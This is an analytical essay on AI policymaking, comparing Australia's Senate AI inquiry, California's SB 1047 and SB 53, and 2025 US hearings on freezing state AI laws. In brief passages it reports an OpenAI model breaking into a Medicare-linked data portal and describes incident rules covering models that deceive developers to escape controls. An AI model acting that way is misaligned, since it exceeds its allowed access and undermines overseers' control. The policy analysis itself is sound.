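Tulsee Doshi of Google said the company did not, by default, train on customer data from its Cloud and Workspace services. When senators asked about Gmail and Google Books, she answered that Google's models were "trained on publicly available information from the web". The committee then listed 28 Google products and asked which of them had supplied user data. Google repeated the general answer and pointed to its privacy policy.

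Amazon confirmed it had used a "limited number of voice recordings" from its Alexa home devices, but it would not say whether it trained on content from Kindle or Prime Video. Meta confirmed it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. It did not answer questions about private messages on WhatsApp and Messenger, or about photographs of children posted by their parents. Senators also asked how someone posting in 2007 could knowingly have agreed to let their posts train a technology that did not yet exist. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of global privacy policy, replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know."

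These replies showed senators how much the companies would disclose voluntarily, and members who agreed on little else drew the same conclusion. McGrath and Reynolds complained of "very unclear responses", and Pocock of "disdain" for governments. The replies don't show that Meta trained on private messages, because a company may also refuse to answer to protect a trade secret or avoid a lawsuit.

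The committee said that its concerns about general-purpose models had "only intensified through the committee's direct interaction with the developers". It recommended that the law name these models as high-risk, which would bring stricter duties on testing and transparency. The developers' refusal to answer questions gave senators another reason to support the idea. This does not meet the test for influence, however, because the government had already raised the idea in a consultation, where some of the same companies had objected to it.

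### Whether high-risk uses need their own law

In September 2024 the government published a proposals paper on "mandatory guardrails", meaning legal duties for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. It offered three ways to impose them. Parliament could adapt existing laws, pass a framework law and amend others to fit it, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. By then the committee had held five of its six hearings, so most witnesses could not comment on these options in person.

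| Text | Does high-risk AI need a dedicated law? | Witnesses and submitters cited on this question |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | Yes, a single act for the whole economy | In favour: Regional Universities Network, Human Rights Law Centre. Doubtful: the broadcaster SBS, Financial Services Council, Governance Institute, Digital Industry Group, Human Rights Commissioner |
| Dissent by McGrath and Reynolds | Only as a last resort | Financial Services Council, Governance Institute, Digital Industry Group |
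| Pocock's additional comments | Yes, with a bill in the next sitting period | None |
| Greens' additional comments | No objection, but high-risk uses are too narrow a focus | None |

The majority took much of its argument from the proposals paper. Many existing laws assume that a human makes each decision, so it can be unclear who is responsible when an AI system makes one. People may also be unable to seek redress if they can't find out how the system worked. The majority thought that amending one law at a time would leave gaps and that Parliament would have to keep passing amendments as the technology changed. It conceded that a single act might duplicate existing rules.

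McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*, did not answer the point about responsibility. They did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but wanted one only for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They cited three organisations in support. The Financial Services Council warned against red tape, the Governance Institute listed existing laws that might cover AI, and the Digital Industry Group, whose members include Google and Meta, wanted the government to clarify and strengthen such laws first. The footnotes for all three cite a single page of the majority's report, not the original submissions.

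That part of the majority's report also included stronger support for the dissent, from Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay. She told the committee that existing laws on subjects such as discrimination already covered new technology, and she wanted the government to adapt them where it could and write specific rules for any gaps. McGrath and Reynolds proposed something similar but didn't mention Finlay, who had no commercial interest to protect. They also ignored the Human Rights Law Centre, which wanted a law like the European Union's AI Act because that act makes developers keep detailed records and disclose how their systems work.

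The majority was almost as unfair to the other side. It wrote that arguments for adapting existing laws came "particularly from the big tech companies developing general purpose AI models". Of the five sources it had quoted for that view, only the Digital Industry Group represents such companies. The report's conclusion does not mention that the Human Rights Commissioner had said something similar.

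The majority also reported "significant support" for a comprehensive law but quoted only two supporters, and one of them, the Regional Universities Network, is a doubtful example. The network wrote that the EU's approach "appears compatible" with the government's plans because both sort AI systems by risk, which isn't a request for a separate act. There may well be more support elsewhere in the 245 submissions. The government's own consultation in 2023 found that consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws, while industry preferred to strengthen existing ones.

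### How each side described costs and harms

McGrath and Reynolds wrote that an AI Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity", but gave no evidence for this claim. To show what was at stake, they cited a forecast that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy. Their source was Steven Worrall, a Microsoft vice-president who had testified in August.

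The Productivity Commission had also given the committee the A$115 billion figure, with a warning. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* quotes the commission as saying that a "robust forward-looking estimate" was difficult because the technology and its use were changing so quickly. The dissent kept Worrall's "could" and "up to" but left out the commission's warning. The figure also matches the top of a range, starting at A$45 billion, in a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia.

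Even a precise estimate of AI's benefits would not have shown how much a law would cost. An AI Act that reduced those benefits by 1% would be much easier to justify than one that halved them, and nobody gave the committee's members a reason to expect either. The majority had no cost estimate to set against the dissent's claim. It argued that companies with the resources to build general-purpose models could afford to comply, which is plausible for Google but doesn't apply to a small clinic that uses AI in a high-risk way. The majority also noted the government's view that low public trust was holding back the use of AI in Australia. If so, regulation might increase productivity, a possibility that McGrath and Reynolds didn't consider.

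Each side hedged its claims about some harms but not others. The majority wrote of "as-yet-unknown potential risks" and treated them as a reason for a broad law that could cover new uses. On copyright, however, it accused the companies of "overt and explicit theft", although no Australian court had ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted works was illegal. McGrath and Reynolds called the same conduct "potential violations" but described the risk to Australians' cybersecurity as "unprecedented".

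McGrath and Reynolds were also selective about harm to workers. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, had called AI-driven surveillance at work "dehumanising, invasive and incompatible with fundamental rights". Its examples included cameras that track workers and the collection of data on their emotions. McGrath and Reynolds said the description was excessive, but mentioned only the monitoring of keystrokes and email.

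### Facts, values or party

The majority and Senators McGrath and Reynolds disagreed about few facts. Both sides thought that AI threatened privacy, copyright and national security, and both quoted or accepted the government's finding that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm. McGrath and Reynolds opposed outright only one of the 13 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), which asked the government to classify AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk. They objected that not every use of AI by "people at work" was high-risk. That is true, but the recommendation covered only AI that affects workers' rights, which would exclude tools such as an employee's spell-checker.

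As in the American climate hearings, the senators disagreed mainly about which mistake would be worse. The majority worried more about leaving people unprotected than about burdening businesses with unnecessary rules, and the dissenters took the opposite view.

The committee's treatment of elections shows the same thing. The majority concluded that AI had not significantly affected the US election, but still endorsed its earlier proposals for rules on AI-generated political material. McGrath and Reynolds quoted that conclusion with approval and inferred that there was no imminent risk to Australian democracy. They opposed some of the proposed rules as restrictions on free speech. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, instead wanted to ban AI in electoral material before the next election. He cited Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner, who had testified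 that deepfake use was growing "at an accelerated rate". After the 2025 election, an official taskforce found that AI had not interfered with the running of the vote and probably had not affected trust in the result. The finding supports the dissenters' short-term forecast, but not their view of free speech.

Party also mattered. The Coalition's two senators, McGrath and Reynolds, were the only ones to dissent, and they accused the Labor government of doing "absolutely nothing" in the ten months since January 2024. This was false, because the government had published a voluntary safety standard and the proposals paper in September, and the two senators discussed the paper in the same document. An opposition has a motive to exaggerate a government's inaction. But party loyalty doesn't explain the disagreement over a dedicated law very well, because a year later Labor ministers took almost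 the same position as the dissenters.

### From mandatory guardrails to existing laws, and partway back

The committee recommended an AI Act, one of three options that the government had published two months earlier. The recommendation is therefore better evidence of what the majority preferred than of what it learned from witnesses.

The government dropped its plans for a dedicated act in 2025, as reported in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Ed Husic, the minister responsible for the proposals paper, lost his post after the May election. In August the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the guardrails until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law. The government's National AI Plan of 2 December relied on existing laws. The commission's advice is a likelier reason for the change than a dissent by two opposition senators.

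The Australian Government (2026) responded to the committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the report. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say whether it accepted or rejected the one for a dedicated law. It wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" and that a new AI Safety Institute would test frontier models and advise regulators but would "not be a regulator". It also cited research projecting that the largest effects on jobs were at least a decade away. The projection assumed the abilities of GPT-4, a model released in 2023.

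The majority had not recommended the institute. Pocock had asked for an AI safety centre in his additional comments, citing Greg Sadler of the Good Ancestors Project, who wanted one on the British model. Several other submitters had also asked for one, and Britain's institute was already well known, so Sadler's testimony does not pass the test. Still, anyone looking for traces of the inquiry in government policy would miss this one if they checked only the majority's recommendations.

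By July 2026 the government was changing course again. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI" that would build on the government's expectations for data centres. In September OpenAI told the government that in June one of its models had broken into a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and ministers ordered a rapid review. On 10 November Albanese announced a law for companies that build frontier AI, with a regulator to enforce it, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure and report incidents quickly. It emerged the next day that the government was also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable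 steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

This partly revives the majority's recommendation on general-purpose models, but not its proposal for a law covering all high-risk uses. An employer that uses a biased AI system to reject applicants would not be covered unless it also built frontier models. The Medicare breach is a better explanation for the new regulator than the 2024 testimony, because ministers already had that testimony when they decided against a dedicated law.

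A new parliamentary committee was examining whether existing laws were adequate for AI. Its report was due on 30 November 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The due date was 20 days after Albanese announced that frontier AI needed a new law.

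## California's two frontier AI bills, 2024–2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. In between, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. SB 53 required much less of AI companies than SB 1047, so its signing does not by itself show that expert advice succeeded where ordinary hearings had failed.

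SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and used about ten times as much computing power as any then-existing model. According to the staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), developers would have to write a safety plan, test each model and be able to shut it down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

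### Two minutes per witness

| Hearing in 2024 | Main witnesses for SB 1047 | Main witnesses against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, 2 April | Sneha Revanur (Encode Justice), Nathan Calvin (Center for AI Safety Action Fund) | Ronak Daylami (California Chamber of Commerce), Jess Miers (Chamber of Progress) |
| Assembly Privacy, 18 June | Sneha Revanur, Ari Kagan (Economic Security California Action) | Ronak Daylami, a scientist from a weather-forecasting company |
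| Assembly Judiciary, 2 July | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Sunny Gandhi (Encode Justice) | Laura Bennett (California Chamber of Commerce), Ion Stoica (University of California, Berkeley) |

Each main witness had about two minutes, so the three hearings together allowed roughly 24 minutes of prepared testimony. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. All the main witnesses in favour came from the three outside groups that promoted the bill as its sponsors, or from a sister organisation of one of them. No company that built frontier models sent a main witness. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as LAist reported, but none of the three was a main witness.

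The testimony also came too late to affect the amendments that each Assembly committee adopted. Staff had already negotiated them, and Wiener accepted them in his opening remarks. In June, Daylami said the Chamber of Commerce was still reading that day's changes, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, apologised for the short notice.

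Members directed many of their questions to Wiener, who had no two-minute limit. The most useful answer in June came from Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and takes no position on legislation. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what the safety tests involved, Painter said they took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. The opponents had warned of "skyrocketing regulatory costs", but they did not dispute Painter's figures or offer their own.

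Bauer-Kahan's claim that everyone believed the European Union's AI Act would require licensing for models this risky also went unchallenged, although it was wrong. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, but not to get a licence.

### Danger, open models, start-ups and liability

Supporters were fairly careful in describing the danger. Kagan told the June hearing that the bill dealt with risks "that current models do not pose but the next generation may". The staff analysis was less consistent. In its technical section, staff wrote that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, and that even models large enough for the bill to cover "may end up being completely harmless". In the opening summary, they praised the bill as a strong framework against a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction",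 a phrase from an open letter by AI company employees. The Lords committee's summary was also more emphatic than its chapter on risk, but it played the danger down.

Stoica told the July hearing that the bill would regulate "hypothetical risks" with tests that did not exist yet. He wanted the state to fund research on tests first and require them later if companies refused to use them, and he pointed out that nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died by the time the government regulated cars. Both were right about cars, but the comparison doesn't help much in deciding what stage AI had reached in 2024.

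Stoica also predicted that if the bill passed, developers in California would stop releasing open models, and within a year everyone would be using open models from abroad, probably from China. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows the chair cutting him off before his third argument. The bill never became law, but by late 2026 the best open models were Chinese. This doesn't refute Stoica, since the bill might have made the shift faster, but other causes were evidently enough to produce it.

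Fortune (2024) reported that opponents said the bill would both stifle start-ups and concentrate power in a few rich companies. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against it. The weather scientist admitted that the bill would not cover the company's current model, but worried that small companies would lose access to the large models they build on. That worry is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on how many developers would have withheld their models, and nobody had an estimate.

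Both sides misdescribed the bill's liability provisions. Bennett said developers would have to "guarantee" that they could prevent certain harms, but the text required "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. Wiener told the June hearing that the attorney general could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened". According to the Assembly committee's staff analysis, the attorney general could also act on an imminent threat to public safety, so a member who trusted Wiener's summary would have thought the bill milder than it was. A month later, Anthropic still read the bill as allowing large penalties before any harm occurred.

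### The letters behind the amendments

The Chamber of Commerce influenced the bill more through its letter than in person. An early version excused developers from most duties if they could show, before training a model, that it would not be dangerous. The letter called this a "perpetual catch-22" because nobody can test a model that does not exist. Staff quoted the letter and agreed that the clause was confusing, but they responded by removing the exemption. This made the bill stricter, since every developer of a covered model would now have the full set of duties. Miers had made a similar point in April, but the letter is the better explanation for the change because staff relied on it.

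Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down a model after other people had downloaded it. Wiener credited them with the amendment that limited the shutdown duty to copies a developer still controls. He described their objection as feedback from the community, so it too probably came from outside the hearings.

The largest changes followed a letter of 23 July 2024 in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature adopted all the company's proposed amendments.

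| Anthropic's request | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Restrict lawsuits before any harm to missing or false safety plans and imminent danger | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count in deciding who is liable for a catastrophe | Adopted |
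| Treat a model with further training as new only if that training cost $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Adopted with the $10 million figure alone |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Still 72 hours |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not adopted |

The $10 million figure is the strongest evidence that the letter influenced the bill. Earlier drafts measured further training only by computing power, and no main witness had mentioned a cost. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has the same figure as the letter. The letter, unlike the oral testimony, therefore passes the test for influence on this point.

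The end of the Frontier Model Division has more than one explanation. In April, Senator Dave Min doubted that California could afford enough capable regulators and suggested a "strip down version" of the bill (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). Irwin raised a similar concern in June. Wiener told KQED that he made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom during a large budget deficit.

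Anthropic's letter provided evidence that few others could supply, such as how applying the company's own safety policy to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. It also offered the support of a company that would have to obey the law, which was valuable to Wiener whether or not the evidence was good. In a second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. Others remained opposed, including House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw "substantial problems".

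### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) highlighted his concern that a law based on the size and cost of models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous, and give the public a false sense of security.

He then asked three academics, Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had opposed SB 1047, as had Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in her AI start-up. On the other side, Dawn Song, a senior adviser to the group, had written a paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), lists 23 authors, including both lawyers and computer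 scientists. The commission of jurists that drafted a bill in Brazil had included no computer scientists.

The group published a draft in March 2025. Critics had about three weeks to respond through a five-question form, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. They had time to study a fixed text, unlike Daylami in June 2024. The group published the final version on 17 June 2025.

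Bommasani and colleagues did not support or oppose any bill. They accepted that the evidence for the most extreme risks was incomplete, but argued that lawmakers could draw on tests, modelling and the history of other industries without waiting for a disaster. One example was tobacco companies, which had known more about the harm than the public did. They therefore focused on getting AI companies to disclose information. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) called this approach "trust but verify".

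A disclosure law can help lawmakers understand the risks, which partly addresses Stoica's view that they should do so before regulating. It doesn't settle the harder question in SB 1047, whether the state should forbid the release of a model that looks dangerous. People who disagree about that can still agree on disclosure, which probably helped the group produce a single report. Outsiders can't see whether Li and Song disagreed or who gave way, just as they can't see the private amendments in a Commons select committee.

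### What reached SB 53

In early 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53 with two main parts, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Both had been in SB 1047. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for published safety plans and incident reports. The 16 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) still had an official subject line that mentioned only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers.

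| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish a safety plan, with redactions | Disclose more about training data, safety, security, testing and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety plan; all publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too |
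| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Protection that might extend to contractors | Employees whose work involves the most serious safety risks |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | No audit; large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part |

Wiener's office credited the working group in a statement that the California Legislature included in its analysis of the bill. The timing supports this. The working group's report led Wiener to put transparency and incident reporting back into a bill, but he did not get the ideas from it, since SB 1047 had already contained a version of every item in the table. The report also gave him an unusual advantage, because the governor had chosen the experts who wrote it.

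SB 53 didn't follow all of the group's advice. It doesn't require developers to disclose training data, and Wiener dropped a plan to require audits starting in 2030 before the final vote. The group was also doubtful about using a developer's size to decide which rules apply, but the bill's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Anthropic's letter had requested the same 15-day deadline a year earlier. The EU's AI Act also gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, so the number could have come from either source.

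SB 53 left out several parts of SB 1047: the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, and the rule that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. SB 53 also lowered the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been 10% of the computing cost of training, which is at least $10 million for a covered model.

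### Whether the second process produced the better law

Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047, but that doesn't make SB 53 the better bill. Which is better depends on the goal. SB 53 is at least as good as SB 1047 for informing the public about how companies manage risk, and the report it requires for each new model is an improvement. SB 1047 would have given the state much more power to stop a reckless company from releasing a dangerous model, although officials might have used that power badly.

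In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own plan but mostly lets the company decide how strict the plan is. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed the bill in September 2025.

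SB 53 went through the same kind of hearings, with the working group added, so the comparison also isn't between hearings and an expert group. After Wiener rewrote much of the bill on the Assembly floor, the privacy committee heard it again on 11 September 2025. Each side again had two witnesses with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

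By then, most leading developers had also published safety plans, and several had signed an EU code of practice with similar duties, so complying with SB 53 would cost them less. Congress had just rejected a proposed freeze on state AI laws. Above all, Wiener had removed the clauses that companies disliked most. Newsom might well have signed a bill limited to disclosure in 2024 without any working group, since Anthropic had already suggested most of its contents.

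Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also don't explain why he signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 would miss small, specialised models, but SB 53 would miss them too, because it has the same threshold and covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The working group may have changed his mind about thresholds, but it seems more likely that he could accept a bill that left out some models once the duties were lighter.

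The working group most clearly improved the quality of the argument. It gave critics a draft and enough time to read it, and it considered what lawmakers should do when the evidence is incomplete, which nobody had time to do in two minutes of testimony. It could also have produced a good argument for a weak law, so the law's text and effects need separate examination.

### The first year in force

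SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the largest developers published the safety plans it requires. The first prominent complaint came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its plan promised for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording of its plan was ambiguous. Outsiders could compare a release with a published promise, as the law intended, but the dispute also shows that a company can benefit from writing its promises vaguely.

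Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and investigations need not be public, so a lack of news about fines is weak evidence that companies are complying. Incident reports are confidential. The emergency office's first yearly summary of them and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

The definition of an incident may also keep the numbers low. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An OpenAI model broke into a data portal linked to Australia's Medicare system in June 2026, but the break-in probably did not meet the definition, based on the facts made public. SB 1047 would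 have covered some incidents that only increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request.

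## The US hearings of May 2025 and the proposed freeze on state AI laws

California could not have enforced SB 53 if Congress had adopted a plan from May 2025 to freeze state AI laws for ten years. The freeze would have been a form of pre-emption, in which a national law blocks state laws on the same subject. Witnesses discussed state AI laws at two congressional hearings that month, but none came from a state government.

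| Hearing | Witnesses | Invited by |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce Committee, 8 May | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (the chipmaker AMD), Michael Intrator (the data centre company CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | The committee, under its Republican chair, Ted Cruz |
| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, 21 May | Sean Heather (US Chamber of Commerce), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute, a free-market think tank), Marc Bhargava (the venture capital firm General Catalyst) | Presumably the Republican majority |
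| The same | Amba Kak (AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry) | The Democrats, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* |

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) stated in advance that Cruz wanted to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation. At the hearing, Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be "quite bad", and she asked whether any witness disagreed. None did, but all four ran or helped to run companies that would have to comply.

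### The vote came before the hearing

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the freeze on 14 May, as a short passage in a large tax and spending bill. Its subcommittee held the hearing on AI regulation a week later. Schakowsky (2025), in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, complained that Republicans had voted for the freeze "last week". By the time she spoke, another committee had worked all night to prepare the bill for the House floor. The House passed it the next morning by one vote.

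The hearing therefore can't have informed the committee's vote. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, said members should have had the discussion first. But the timing doesn't prove that Republicans arranged the hearing to justify a decision they had already made. Representative Jay Obernolte says in the official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), that the hearing "predates our markup", apparently meaning that the committee had planned it before the markup. He found it interesting that the hearing had turned into a debate about the freeze. The committee's briefing memo covered European regulation as well as state laws, and several Republicans asked mostly about Europe.

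Members had also studied the subject through a bipartisan House task force on AI, chaired by Obernolte, which published a 273-page report in December 2024. According to the Democrats' opening statement, the task force had recommended that Congress study pre-emption and make any pre-emption precise in its definitions and scope. The freeze covered any AI or automated decision-making system, so the committee didn't follow this expert advice.

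An earlier hearing may have had more influence. On 8 April, Thierer told a House science subcommittee that Congress should override state AI proposals or put a moratorium on them, according to his own account for the R Street Institute. Obernolte chaired that subcommittee and was defending a moratorium five weeks later. This nearly meets the test for influence, because a moratorium is a fairly distinctive remedy. But Obernolte could have got the idea from the same proposal that Thierer had published a year before, or from OpenAI's request to the White House in March for relief from state laws.

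### A thousand bills

The main evidence for urgency was the committee memo's statement that state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025. Representative John Joyce repeated the figure in the chair's opening statement, and Thierer, Heather and Obernolte also used it.

They used the figure in different ways. Heather was careful, saying that companies would face costs "to the degree that some of those make it across the finish line". Thierer asked his audience to imagine an entrepreneur facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions", as if most of the bills would pass. Obernolte at first correctly referred to bills introduced, but a minute later he referred to "a thousand different State laws". No member asked how many of the bills had passed.

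The count probably came from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly in its public tracker, which combines the interests of many clients. That is sensible for lobbyists who don't want to miss a relevant bill, but it makes the total a poor measure of regulation.

In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reviewed the bills and found that roughly 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. Some would have helped the industry. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited a narrower tracker, which listed only bills that applied to private companies in general.

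| What was counted | Bills in 2025 |
|---|---|
| "AI-related" in the broad sense | More than 1,000 |
| Really about AI, by Adler's estimate | About 600 |
| Also putting specific requirements on developers | About 60 |
| Applying to private companies in general (narrower tracker, July) | 56 |
| Of those 56, passed by July | 6 |

Adler thought that at most about 40 of the bills proposed each year mattered for frontier AI, and that most of those would fail, since about 80% of state bills do. The Consumer Federation opposed deregulation, and its narrow count may be too low for some companies, such as a start-up that sells software to hospitals and also has to follow rules written only for health care. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* found that only 35 of 91 bills on transparency and labelling applied across sectors, and 16 were about health.

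PolitiFact reported that by mid-June, 28 states and the US Virgin Islands had adopted or enacted AI measures that year. Kak told the House hearing that about half of the proposed legislation was on deepfakes. She gave no source, and nobody questioned that figure either.

Even an accurate count would reveal little about how much state laws cost developers or whether they conflict. Complying with one strict California law could cost a developer more than complying with fifty disclosure rules elsewhere, and two laws conflict only if a company can't obey both. Thierer came closest to showing a conflict when he pointed out that state bills defined even "artificial intelligence" differently, but no one at the House hearing named two state laws that a company couldn't obey at the same time.

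### A compliance cost from another continent

Brett Guthrie, who chaired the full House committee, said a study had put the cost of complying with just one requirement of the European Union's AI Act at €330,000. When Representative Gabe Evans asked what contradictory state laws would cost, Heather repeated the figure and then mentioned the 1,000 bills.

The number almost certainly comes from a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies led for the European Commission. It estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to have such a system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Many makers of medical devices or machinery already have one. Guthrie and Heather gave the top of the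 range without saying that it applies to companies starting from scratch.

The expense would be serious for a two-person start-up that makes high-risk AI. But it is almost no guide to the cost of American state laws, most of which require no such system. Heather admitted this when he told Evans that he didn't know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's AI law, the broadest in the country, because states were not yet enforcing such laws. His answer was probably the most informative one anyone gave about costs. Evans then moved on to ask whether national rules would bring in more revenue.

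### Altman on government approval

In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. On 8 May 2025, Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU in adopting a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

Cruz's question was loaded. He cited California's SB 1047 as an example of states copying Europe and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature had passed it and the governor had vetoed it. Neither SB 1047 nor the EU's AI Act required developers to get government permission to release a general-purpose model. The licensing agency that Altman had proposed was the closest match to Cruz's description.

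Altman's main reason was competition. He thought American influence depended on people around the world wanting to use American products, and he expected them to switch if regulation held those products back. OpenAI was already launching some features late in Europe because of what he called a long process there. He also worried that governments would set standards before the industry had worked out good ones. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that experience had made him "more afraid" that regulation "could go too far".

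This explains a change of emphasis better than a reversal. China was already a competitor in 2023, and Altman's proposed licences would have applied only to models above a threshold. Altman didn't tell Schatz why such a licence would now do more harm than good, and Schatz didn't ask. Schatz said he knew of nobody on his side who was proposing European-style approval.

Critics think Altman's 2023 position was never very firm. In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. By 2025, OpenAI wanted the federal government's help with permits and electricity for Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project, and the new administration disliked AI regulation. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, Goldman (2025) described the senators Altman faced as largely friendly and deferential.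 In both 2023 and 2025, Altman's answer suited the chair who had invited him.

Smith had also changed his position. In September 2023 he told Blumenthal's subcommittee that he supported licences for some advanced models, but now he agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements". Because the leaders of two rival companies moved in the same direction, the political climate is a likelier cause than one man's experience. This is consistent with the critics' view, although it doesn't show that either man was insincere.

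Some reports made the reversal look larger than it was. Tech Policy Press wrote in its summary that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. But Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman later told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process.

### The case for pre-emption and the states' reply

The best argument for pre-emption is that a developer usually sells the same model in all 50 states. If one large state sets strict rules for how companies build models, those rules apply in practice to everyone, including people who had no vote there. Differences between state laws also cost small companies more in proportion to their size. Bhargava had run a digital-asset start-up that struggled to compete with a bigger firm because it couldn't afford lawyers to study each state's rules.

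Supporters could also point to Colorado, whose Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a broad AI law in 2024, complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", and then backed a federal moratorium. Thierer also cited Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but that example supports the other side at least as well, because Congress has less need to block state bills if governors veto the ones they consider excessive.

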